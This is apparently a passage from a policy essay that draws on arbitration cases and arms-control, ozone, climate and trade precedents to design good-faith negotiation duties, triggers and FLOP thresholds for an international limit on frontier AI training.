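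The standard of proof can be high. In a 1925 arbitration between Chile and Peru, which Mik quotes, the arbitrator said that the failure of particular talks does not prove bad faith. The accusing party needs "clear and convincing evidence" rather than inferences that the other side can dispute. A government that suspects stalling therefore has to collect its evidence during the talks.

### Why a court won't write the missing agreement

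A state can fully comply with a duty to negotiate without reaching a treaty, but a duty to conclude requires the treaty itself. If the parties set no date for concluding it, Mik says they must reach agreement within a reasonable time, and he admits that the duty is then harder to distinguish from a duty to negotiate.

Poland argued in 1931 that Lithuania was obliged to conclude a railway agreement, not only to negotiate one. If so, a court could have found Lithuania in breach for failing to conclude it, even though the two countries had not settled the terms of the technical and administrative agreements they also needed to reopen the line.

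The same problem would arise with an AI treaty. Suppose two states promise to agree by a certain date on a cap for training runs, set somewhere between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. If the date passes without an agreement, a court can find that they broke the promise, and perhaps which of them blocked the agreement. It cannot set the cap at 3 × 10^26, because neither state has consented to that figure or allowed the court to pick one. Under a bare duty to negotiate, a court has even less basis for a ruling, since the parties have not agreed on a range.

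The Aminoil arbitrators faced a gap like this. The company had accepted the Abu Dhabi Formula in principle, but the parties never agreed on how to apply it to an oilfield with unusually high costs. The arbitrators held that they could not complete the bargain unless both sides consented. In 1997 the International Court of Justice took a similar approach to a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. The court told the two countries to negotiate in good faith to achieve the aims of their 1977 treaty, according to a United Nations summary.

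There are two main exceptions. The parties can give someone else the power to fill the gap, as the Treaty of Versailles did for Germany and Poland. They can also promise to join an existing treaty, which leaves no gap to fill. Mik's example is that countries joining the European Union must accede to its existing agreements with outsiders. A state could similarly promise now to join any frontier AI treaty that a named group of other states brings into force, though it would be accepting terms it had not yet seen.

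### A checklist for a monitor

A joint secretariat, a mediator or an official in each delegation has to keep track of what each side does, and can use the cases to decide what to record.

| What to watch | What to keep on file | What suggests stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Invitations, agendas and minutes | The party avoids fixing a date, or comes only to repeat its objections |
| Authority of delegates | Letters of authority, and a list of questions that delegates could not answer | Delegates refer every proposal to their capital and never bring back a reply |
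| Reasoned replies | Each proposal next to the written reply to it | The party sends the same reply to different proposals |
| Willingness to modify a position | A dated list of each side's offers | The party's terms are identical in the first and last sessions |
| Delay | The dates of requests and answers, with any explanation | Long gaps have no explanation, or the explanation turns out to be false |
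| Agreed procedure | The rules of procedure and every departure from them | The party skips expert meetings or ignores the mediator |
| Conduct outside the room | Public statements, satellite images, electricity use and chip purchases | The party takes steps that would make the proposed limit pointless |

The dated list of offers is probably the most useful item. It helped France, and a similar list would have shown that both sides changed their positions in the Kuwait case. The authority of delegates is the least settled item, because none of these cases was decided on it, but it matters in practice. In 1949 France and Spain gave the question of Lake Lanoux to a commission of engineers who could study it but not decide it. The commission met that August, then did nothing useful for years. The Arbitral Tribunal did not treat this as bad faith by either government.

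Delay by itself is weak evidence too. The talks in Kuwait stopped for almost a year, and the arbitrators blamed nobody. Walking out is not always a breach either. Mik cites a 2006 arbitration between Barbados and Trinidad and Tobago, in which the tribunal held that states need not continue talks that show every sign of being unproductive. A monitor should therefore record the reasons a party gives for a pause or a walkout, and whether the facts support them.

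### State A's record

Suppose State A and State B have signed the clause proposed earlier for the United States and China. They must negotiate in good faith on a limit, but neither has to accept any particular one. State A's largest training run so far used 10^27 FLOP. Over ten months, State B proposes a ceiling at that level, then one three times as high, then a limit based on capability tests.

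State A attends all twelve sessions and rejects all three proposals. It refuses to hand over the results of its own capability evaluations, saying they are secret for security reasons. In the eighth month, a company in State A starts a 10^28 FLOP training run with the government's permission.

State A's attendance counts in its favour but does not settle whether it negotiated. Nor does the number of rejections, since the clause lets it reject any particular ceiling. State A would probably satisfy the duty if it explained that the first ceiling would stop research it considered essential, and offered in the fourth session to accept a capability limit with a higher threshold, because its position would have moved on something that matters to State B. It would probably be in breach if its delegates read out the same statement twelve times and made no proposal of their own. Adding reasons to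 the statement might not be enough, since Germany had given reasons too.

State B would have to prove all this from the minutes, both sides' written proposals and the dates when those proposals changed. A public statement by State A's leader that the country will never accept any limit would help, but leaked instructions to its delegates to keep talking until the new run had finished would help more.

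State A's refusal to share its evaluation results is unlikely to be a breach in itself, because a bare duty to negotiate doesn't expressly require disclosure. By contrast, France had to give notice of its works because the 1866 text required it. A state can also have honest reasons for withholding results, since they may reveal how to misuse a model or break into a particular computer system.

Refusing to share results may still weaken State A's case. If State A rejects a capability limit because it says its models are safe, but lets nobody check, its reason is hard to take seriously. The monitor should record which results State B asked for and whether State A offered a summary or let a neutral expert see them. If State A had already shown the same results to an ally or a commercial customer, its claim that they must stay secret would look less honest.

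**The new run.** According to the Lake Lanoux arbitrators, a state does not have to suspend its activities because of a dispute unless it has agreed to. They thought talks go better if the parties hold back for a while, and said states normally promise to do this, but they would not presume a promise to hold back until an agreement is reached. On that view, the run does not breach a bare duty to negotiate.

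Mik maintains that a duty to negotiate implies a duty not to jeopardise the final agreement. In a 2007 arbitration about the sea boundary between Guyana and Suriname, the tribunal explained that such a duty forbids only activity in the disputed waters that makes a final agreement harder to reach, especially if it permanently changes the seabed, as oil production can. State B could reasonably counter that a trained model is similarly permanent, because people can copy it and nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

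But the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea expressly obliged Guyana and Suriname not to jeopardise an agreement, and State A's clause contains no such words, so the run alone would probably not be a breach. The run would count against State A if the state had twice asked for more time to study a ceiling while the company was already booking chips for it. Chip deliveries, electricity records and satellite images could establish when the preparations began, and the minutes would show what the delegates said at the time.

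State B could have avoided most of these arguments by asking for a more specific text. These paragraphs could follow the four in the earlier clause:

> 5. Each Party shall send delegates whom it has authorised in writing to make proposals and to accept them subject to ratification.
>
> 6. Each Party shall submit a written proposal at least every sixty days. It shall answer each of the other Party's proposals in writing, with reasons, within thirty days.
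>
> 7. A Party that relies on evaluation results to reject a proposal shall show them to a panel of experts whom both Parties have approved, under agreed secrecy rules.
>
> 8. A Party shall give the other sixty days' written notice before it permits a training run that uses more computation than any earlier run in its territory.

Under this text, State A would breach paragraph 6 if it submitted no proposals, and State B could prove the breach by showing that none were on file. State A would breach paragraph 7 if it relied on its evaluations but refused to show them even to the panel, and paragraph 8 if it started the run without notice. If State A gave notice, it could still go ahead, because only a standstill would stop the run.

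### Whether good faith is too vague to breach

Tael (2016), in *Obligation to Negotiate in Good Faith and the Consequences of a Breach*, calls good faith a vague notion and says the lack of clear rules on negotiating leaves too much room for interpretation. A sceptic could add that tribunals examined how France, Kuwait, Aminoil and North Macedonia had negotiated and found none of them at fault.

Tribunals have applied these standards and ruled against other governments. In the Greek and German case, the arbitrators examined the governments' correspondence and decided that it was not negotiation. In the 2007 arbitration between Guyana and Suriname, the tribunal found that both had broken their duties. Guyana had allowed an oil company to prepare exploratory drilling in disputed waters without properly informing Suriname and seeking its cooperation. Suriname had responded by sending patrol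 boats to order the rig away when it should have tried to talk.

However, an outsider could easily identify what Guyana and Suriname did, and their treaty required "every effort", which is more than a bare duty to negotiate requires. The Interim Accord case is a clearer comparison because the same judges applied two promises from the same treaty. They found that Greece had broken its specific promise not to object to its neighbour's membership, but Greece could not prove that its neighbour had broken the general promise to negotiate.

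The sceptic is therefore partly right. A tribunal can find that a government has breached a bare duty to negotiate if it refuses to meet or never changes its position. It is much less likely to find a breach if the government makes a small concession every few months, answers letters politely and lets its companies train larger models in the meantime. That government's list of offers might look like France's, and State B would have to persuade the tribunal that the concessions were too small to be sincere.

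## What earlier promises to negotiate produced

Most of the duties to negotiate that courts have examined concerned a single boundary, railway or oilfield. Promises to negotiate limits on weapons, pollution and subsidies are closer to what a drafter would want for frontier AI. Few reached a court, so the evidence is what the talks produced and how long they took. The quickest talks led to a treaty in two and a half years. The oldest promise dates from 1968, and the parties still have not agreed on the disarmament treaty it describes.

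### Nuclear disarmament without a date

In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, under Article VI, every party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The article sets no start date or deadline for the talks.

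Article III of the treaty is more exact than Article VI. It requires states without nuclear weapons to negotiate inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first of those talks had to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and each agreement had to take effect within 18 months of the start of talks. Some states were very late. North Korea joined in December 1985 and had no inspection agreement in force until April 1992. That delay could be measured because Article III set time limits, whereas Article VI has no fixed deadline.

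In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court split seven to seven on the main part of its advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), and the president's casting vote decided it. Although the Assembly had not asked about Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the judges described it as "an obligation to achieve a precise result", namely nuclear disarmament in all its aspects. All fourteen agreed that states must pursue the negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion.

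On this reading, Article VI is closer to a duty to conclude than to a duty to negotiate, even though the parties had settled none of the terms of disarmament. The verb "pursue" is weak support for so strong a duty, and *The Meaning of Article VI*, a study of how to interpret the clause, treats its exact scope as uncertain. Advisory opinions also do not bind states, and when the Marshall Islands sued three nuclear-armed states over the duty, the Court dismissed the cases without deciding whether anyone had broken it. Even if the 1996 reading is right, the duty has no deadline, so nobody can say when a nuclear power breached it.

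The two largest nuclear powers did negotiate, and their arsenals are far smaller than at the height of the Cold War. The nine nuclear-armed states still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90% of them American or Russian, according to Swedish estimates in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Much of the reduction came as the Cold War ended, when both countries had many other reasons to disarm, so it is hard to say how much Article VI contributed.

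The last treaty in that series was New START, signed in 2010, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Its expiry on 5 February 2026 left the two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than fifty years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too. President Trump ignored the offer and called for a new treaty that included China, which refused to take part.

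The NPT's members, which now number 191 according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), normally review the treaty every five years. The review that ended in May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. The main reason this time was a quarrel between the United States and Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty worked together to strip specific commitments from the draft, though they disagreed about much else. Geo News reported that an earlier version called on Washington and Moscow to start negotiating a successor to New START, but that this call was later dropped. The final draft recommended only "constructive dialogue".

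The American and Chinese delegates to the conference also disagreed about who has to negotiate with whom. The American delegate said that all five nuclear-weapon states have responsibilities under Article VI, and pointed to an American proposal for talks among several powers. China's delegate replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its own responsibility onto others. Article VI does not settle this, because it binds "each of the Parties" without specifying which of them must negotiate together.

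In November 2026, 58 years after the NPT opened for signature, the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers promised only to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration that Trump, Putin and Xi released at their Shenzhen summit contained no timetable and no plan for arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

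### Chemical weapons and the wait for inspections

In the late 1960s diplomats were discussing a joint ban on biological and chemical weapons. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, since armies had less use for them and governments might accept a ban without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Some states feared that chemical weapons would now drop off the agenda. To reassure them, the parties undertook in Article IX to continue negotiations in good faith "with a view to reaching early agreement" on banning chemical weapons and destroying existing stocks.

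Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention committed its parties to negotiate toward "early agreement" on banning chemical weapons, but agreement took almost 21 years. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in 1997. For much of that time, the main obstacle was inspection. Chemical plants are common and many have peaceful uses, so a ban would have meant little without foreign inspections. The United States proposed short-notice inspections in 1984, and the Soviet Union resisted them until 1987. Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s, against Iran and its own Kurdish population, made a ban more urgent, and then the Cold War ended. Article IX kept the subject on the agenda throughout, but it probably did less than these events to produce the treaty.

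The chemical weapons treaty took longer to negotiate than the biological weapons treaty, but it worked better. In 2023 international inspectors confirmed that its members had destroyed all the chemical stockpiles they had declared. The Soviet Union kept a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 biological weapons convention, and Finke cites Boris Yeltsin's admission of a violation. That convention's members later spent six years trying to add an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

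Verification will therefore probably take up much of any negotiation over a verified limit on frontier training. Engineers can start working on verification before governments agree on a ceiling, and a duty to negotiate could require this early work.

### Strategic arms and a five-year threat

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, together known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. In its Article VII, the two countries promised to "continue active negotiations" on offensive weapons.

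Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, also warned on 9 May that if the two countries did not agree more complete limits on offensive arms within five years, this could jeopardise the supreme interests of the United States and would be a basis for leaving the ABM Treaty. The promise therefore came with a standstill, a deadline and a consequence for missing it, none of which Article VI or Article IX had.

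The deadline passed in 1977 without a new treaty. The United States did not carry out its threat, and both governments said they would keep observing the freeze. President Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, seven years after SALT I. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the treaty never entered into force.

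Whether SALT II met Smith's condition is debatable. It came two years late, and neither side has ratified it, so it is hard to call it an agreement "achieved". Nobody had to decide, because the United States still wanted the ABM Treaty. When the United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush gave different reasons, which Finke lists as missile threats from terrorists and rogue states and the changed world after the Soviet collapse. Smith's statement only gave his government a justification for leaving. It did not trigger withdrawal automatically, and acting on it would have meant giving up a treaty the United States valued.

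The freeze limited only the number of launchers. Both sides were learning to mount several warheads on one missile, so the number of warheads kept rising while negotiations continued. An AI standstill that counts only FLOP would similarly leave developers free to improve their algorithms.

### Ozone, climate and the framework method

According to *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a framework convention usually sets common objectives and broad commitments, and creates permanent bodies such as a secretariat and a regular conference of the parties. States normally join later protocols separately, so a state can accept the convention and refuse every protocol.

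The ozone treaties are the best evidence that promising to negotiate can work. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, states agreed to cooperate on measures with the aim of adopting protocols, but they set no deadline. The conference that adopted the convention also passed a resolution asking the United Nations Environment Programme to organise talks on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals suspected of destroying ozone, and to hold a treaty conference in 1987 if possible. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

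Several things made this easier than nuclear disarmament. A few countries and companies made most of the world's CFCs. Substitutes looked feasible, and DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Two months after the Vienna signing, British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which raised public concern. Firm proof that CFCs caused it came only after the Montreal deal.

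The 1992 framework convention on climate change contained no binding emissions cuts. In April 1995 its members met in Berlin, decided that its commitments were inadequate, and adopted the Berlin Mandate, a decision to negotiate stronger ones for industrialised countries and finish in 1997. They met that deadline, adopting the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997.

The negotiators met the deadline by leaving their biggest disagreement unresolved. The mandate ruled out new commitments for developing countries, and in July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining a treaty on those terms. The United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified Kyoto. The protocol entered into force only in 2005, eleven years after the framework convention, compared with a gap of about four months for the equivalent ozone agreements.

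In both cases a conference decision set the date. The 1985 resolution was not legally binding, and the Vienna Convention's wording on protocols was loose. The two fastest results are therefore weak evidence that a strict legal duty helps, and stronger evidence that scheduling the conference does.

### Farm trade and pandemics

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Agriculture, signed in 1994, shows that setting a start date can get talks to open on time. Article 20 required members to begin new talks on farm subsidies and tariffs one year before the end of the six-year period for making the first cuts. The talks opened in early 2000. In 2001 ministers made them part of a wider negotiation, the Doha Round, which they planned to finish by 1 January 2005.

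They missed that date. The round broke down in 2008, partly over how far developing countries could raise tariffs to shield their farmers from a surge of imports. In December 2015 members agreed to end export subsidies for farm products, but they never agreed the broader cuts. Every member could comply with Article 20 just by attending the talks in 2000. The organisation had around 150 members in 2008, worked by consensus, and treated the Doha topics as a package, so a government unhappy about one topic could hold up the others. Its talks on fishing subsidies also overran their deadline.

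The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement has a different safeguard, because it cannot open for signature until members adopt an annex on the hardest subject. The annex is meant to settle what vaccines and tests countries receive when they share samples of dangerous pathogens. Members adopted the main text in May 2025, a year later than planned, and gave themselves until May 2026 to finish the annex.

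This agreement is too recent to show what such promises produce. Under its design, rich countries cannot ratify the easy parts and then lose interest in the annex, as the United States could with climate protocols, but the whole agreement has to wait until the annex is settled. If an AI treaty worked this way, a state that wanted no limit could also hold up the agreed parts, including inspections or incident reporting.

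### Comparing the results

The times below run from the signature or adoption of the promise to the signature or adoption of the result.

| Promise | Deadline | Time to a result | Result | Conditions that probably mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article VI (1968) | None | No disarmament treaty after 58 years | American and Russian cuts, with no cap since February 2026 | Nuclear powers see no substitute for deterrence and disagree about who must negotiate |
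| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IX (1972) | None, only "early agreement" | 20 years 9 months | Chemical Weapons Convention, in force from 1997 | Many states had relevant industries, and the ban needed intrusive inspections |
| SALT I, Article VII (1972) | Five years, by American statement | 7 years 1 month | SALT II, which never entered into force | There were two parties, and satellites could count launchers but not warheads |
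| Vienna Convention and its resolution on CFCs (1985) | 1987, if possible | 2 years 6 months | Montreal Protocol, in force from 1989 | There were few producers, and substitutes looked feasible |
| Berlin Mandate (1995) | 1997 | 2 years 8 months | Kyoto Protocol, without the United States | Fossil fuels were hard to replace, and developing countries had no new duties |
| Agreement on Agriculture, Article 20 (1994) | Start by 2000, later an end date of January 2005 | 21 years 8 months | An end to export subsidies, but no broader cuts | The members worked by consensus and had linked many topics |

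A handful of chosen cases cannot prove what caused success, though they can cast doubt on simple explanations. These cases are all famous, and a fair test would also include promises that have been forgotten. The possible causes are also hard to separate. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention had better inspections than its predecessors, but it also arrived just after the Cold War.

Settled science does not seem to explain why some promises to negotiate led to limits and others did not. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The promise to negotiate nuclear disarmament has not produced it, even though everyone knew what a nuclear weapon does to a city. Governments may therefore not need to wait for researchers to agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Such agreement may not help much anyway if the obstacle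 is that each side wants the technology.

Having few parties helps, but the United States and the Soviet Union still spent seven years negotiating SALT II. The set of important parties can also change. The United States wants China in nuclear talks because China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to figures in the Los Angeles Times. A promise between the United States and China on frontier training would need a way to bring in a third country before its laboratories caught up.

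Verification affected both the speed and the quality of agreements. Satellites made the launcher freeze possible in 1972 without anyone entering a Soviet base. They could help verify limits on AI by finding large data centres, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Verifying a training limit would therefore be more like verifying the chemical ban than the launcher freeze.

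Substitutes can make a limit easier to accept, or they can undermine it. A manufacturer that replaced CFCs could still sell refrigerators, so the limit cost it less than it had feared. A government that put more warheads on each missile preserved the danger that the freeze was meant to contain. A laboratory under a training limit could turn to profitable work on existing models, which would make the limit easier to accept, or to algorithms that make a smaller training run just as dangerous, which would undermine it.

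Ozone and climate negotiators met their deadlines, while SALT and Doha negotiators missed theirs. The two promises with no deadline had the longest waits for a first treaty on their main subject. Deadlines seem to help when governments already want some agreement and can accept a modest one, but they do little to sway a government that prefers no agreement.

Even the ozone timetable is slow for AI. On the slowest estimate Barnett cites, the computation needed for a given capability would fall sixteenfold in two and a half years, and more than 2,000-fold in the seven years between SALT I and SALT II. Unless AI progress slows a great deal, frontier training would need restraints during negotiations, because none of the six promises produced a new agreement quickly enough to do without them.

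### Whether the Council of Europe's convention already contains the duty

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty for signature, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The treaty does not require its parties to negotiate a limit on frontier training.

The convention requires its parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16 comes closest to a limit, because it requires each party to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban. But each government makes that assessment for itself, and the article concerns uses of AI, whereas a training limit applies before anyone uses the model. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* lists activities before deployment among the convention's exceptions, along with national security, defence and private actors.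 A conference of the parties can discuss how to develop the treaty, and its members could propose a training limit there, but they are not obliged to.

The negotiations explain some of this. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, describes talks dominated by the European Commission and the United States. The Commission wanted a text compatible with the European Union's AI Act and slowed the talks until it had a mandate from EU governments, so serious negotiation began only in spring 2023. American officials wanted to avoid committing to rules before Congress acted, and pressed for a text that covered only public bodies. Many European governments accepted looser terms in the hope that more countries would join. China did not take part. The drafters finished quickly, in about two years, by exempting most of the companies and purposes that a limit on frontier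 training would have to cover.

### The case for a new framework convention

José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas argue in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* for a separate convention open to all states. They worry that the United States and its allies will write one set of rules while China leads developing countries towards another. A single convention with vague first commitments might include both groups, and negotiators could add detail as they learned more about the technology. A detailed treaty written today might lock in its mistakes, because multilateral treaties are very hard to amend.

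Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that framework conventions have drawbacks. Governments may treat a convention's vague minimum requirements as all they need to do. The protocols can also take decades, and the two on biodiversity entered into force ten and twenty-one years after their convention. Villalobos and Maas also report an argument by the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück that states tend to choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, and that the deadlock remains when they start to write the protocol.

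To reduce these risks, their hybrid convention would list further protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps within set periods. This duty to negotiate would be much better than Article VI's because it would specify the subjects and could set deadlines. The convention would also start verification early and make access to markets or AI benefits depend on compliance. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions give some support for using such economic incentives.

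The trouble with the hybrid is that matters on which states agree go into the convention, while contested ones go onto the list. Villalobos and Maas hope that bans on some highly advanced systems would go into the convention, and point to UN resolutions in which governments endorsed "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. But governments can endorse those words without accepting any limit on training. After the American and Chinese statements of September 2026, a training limit looks certain to end up on the list.

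The 1989 Basel Convention was a hybrid that regulated shipments of hazardous waste in detail but left liability for damage to a later protocol. Under Article 12, the parties were to pursue that protocol "as soon as practicable". They adopted it ten years later, and 25 years after that it had still not entered into force because too few states had ratified it.

A broad convention may still suit incident reporting, shared research and help for poorer countries, which get most of their value from wide membership. A short agreement among the few states that host frontier laboratories looks like the better model for the training limit itself. Those states could borrow the interim freeze from SALT I and the fixed conference date from the ozone talks, and define the freeze in a unit that accounts for better algorithms. Other countries could join later, though those that host large data centres should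 take part from the beginning.

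## Choosing the measurements that start and guide the talks

A promise to negotiate can use a measurement in two ways. The measurement can trigger the duty to negotiate, for example if two governments agree to open talks once any AI model passes a certain test. It can also narrow what the negotiators may decide, for example if the governments agree beforehand that the limit must lie between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. In contract law, a benchmark that narrows the outcome can sometimes make a promise enforceable when it would otherwise be too incomplete.

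If talks start too early, the parties lose some months of their diplomats' time, but if a faulty measurement narrows the outcome, they may be left with a bad limit for years. Drafters can therefore use a crude measurement that nobody can dispute to start the talks, and more informative but more arguable ones to guide the negotiators.

### Finke's conditions for relaxing a limit

Finke has studied how to choose such conditions for relaxing a limit that already exists. He supposes that the NATO countries and China have capped the computation in a training run, and asks what should allow them to raise the cap. He looked for precedents in agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate, but found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most of their exit rules deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

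He judges conditions by four criteria. Accuracy means a condition tracks the real risk, even when companies spend heavily on satisfying it or someone else works to block it. Verifiability means all parties can tell when the condition holds and trust the evidence. Preservation of sovereignty means a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes, since a state with no way out is more likely to cheat. Precedent favours conditions that have worked in earlier treaties.

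Of four criteria for choosing a condition, Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order depends on his assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect it to bring large economic gains. The last three criteria matter less to a government that fears AI more, while accuracy matters more to one that expects larger gains, because it loses a lot if the cap stays after the danger has passed.

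He then rates seven kinds of condition:

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the cap stays unless all parties agree | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
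| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to withstand AI's effects. It is the only condition that Finke rates as highly accurate, but he finds it hard to define. A council of experts could estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe, though governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being overruled. A technical test would be narrower and could mislead. In one exercise he describes, testers spent a combined 3,000 hours attacking a model, and no one got harmful output from it in every one of the ten test cases. Once anyone could try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

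Finke therefore recommends letting the states specify the conditions later. His agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social upheaval. The states would have to approve them, because an organisation acting alone might be too lax or too strict. If the states could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built.

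This is close to a duty to negotiate with a cap already in place, but five years is a long time to leave a cap in FLOP unchanged. On the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, developers could by then stay under a fixed cap and still reach capabilities that would have required 243 times as much computation when the agreement was signed. Finke expects the cap only to rise, so his organisation could spend those five years deciding when to raise it while better algorithms were already making it less restrictive.

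His ranking also needs to change for a condition that only starts talks. Such a condition barely affects sovereignty, since no state has to accept any limit. Verifiability should come first, because a reluctant government can use a dispute over whether the duty has begun as an excuse not to negotiate. Accuracy matters most once the measurement narrows the range of possible outcomes.

### Six possible triggers

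A party may be able to manipulate the measurement used as a trigger, and it may have to reveal secrets to prove that the measurement is accurate. Finke's criteria do not treat these two problems separately. The ratings below, like his, are judgements.

| Trigger | Accuracy | Verifiability | Ease of gaming | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | None, since it ignores what models can do | Complete | Very hard, though companies can rush to train beforehand | None |
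| Training FLOP | Medium, and falling as algorithms improve | Medium, with access to records or chips | Medium, by splitting or misreporting runs | The size and timing of runs |
| Installed chips | Low, since the same chips also serve customers | High for large sites | Medium, by using small or foreign sites | Few |
| Capability scores | High for tasks a computer can mark, lower for others | Medium, with access to the model | Easy if the developer chooses what to submit | Abilities of unreleased models |
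| AI's share of AI research | High in principle | Low | Easy if companies report on themselves | Research methods and plans |
| Serious incidents | Low, and often too late | Medium, since the cause may be unclear | Medium, by hiding or staging them | Details of the failure |

Incidents are the most politically attractive trigger, because a disaster can make reluctant governments act. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. It can be unclear whether the AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm. He also warns that someone could cause incidents on purpose to keep a limit in place, and someone could do the same to start talks. An incident trigger is useful as an extra way to start talks early, but relying on it alone would mean waiting for the harm that the limit is meant to prevent.

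### FLOP thresholds and how to revise them

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires developers to get approval from the coalition's authorities for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, which the authorities then monitor. Smaller runs need no approval. So that compliance can be checked, the draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored building.

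The drafters chose low thresholds because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. Several models already exceed the upper threshold, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A trigger set that low would start the talks at once.

The parties could change the thresholds during the negotiations or after the agreement took effect. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification. The drafters want few states to have a say in modifying the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly. But if the two founding members disagreed, the existing thresholds would presumably stay in place and would permit more capable models each year.

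The states could reduce that problem by agreeing on a formula before they agree on a figure. To offset algorithmic progress by a factor of r each year, a ceiling that starts at C has to fall to C / r^t after t years. If r is 3, a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP falls to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Negotiators would then have to settle only the starting figure and who estimates r. Who estimates r matters because if r were 60, the highest estimate Barnett cites, the ceiling after one year would be a twentieth of what it would be if r were 3.

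Measures of computing power can also miss a change in the pace of AI progress. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. A trigger based on a jump in FLOP or installed chips might therefore not have detected the change.

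### What a time horizon measures

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to estimate it. METR times professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as they work through a set of tasks, then has an AI model attempt each task six times. It fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people ten hours in much less time.

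In the original study, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. They also warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

One reason is a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks in January, only 31 of which took a person eight hours or more. By May it was labelling any reading above 16 hours unreliable. The November set includes longer tasks, but calibrating them takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of fifty 100-hour tasks would take 10,000 hours.

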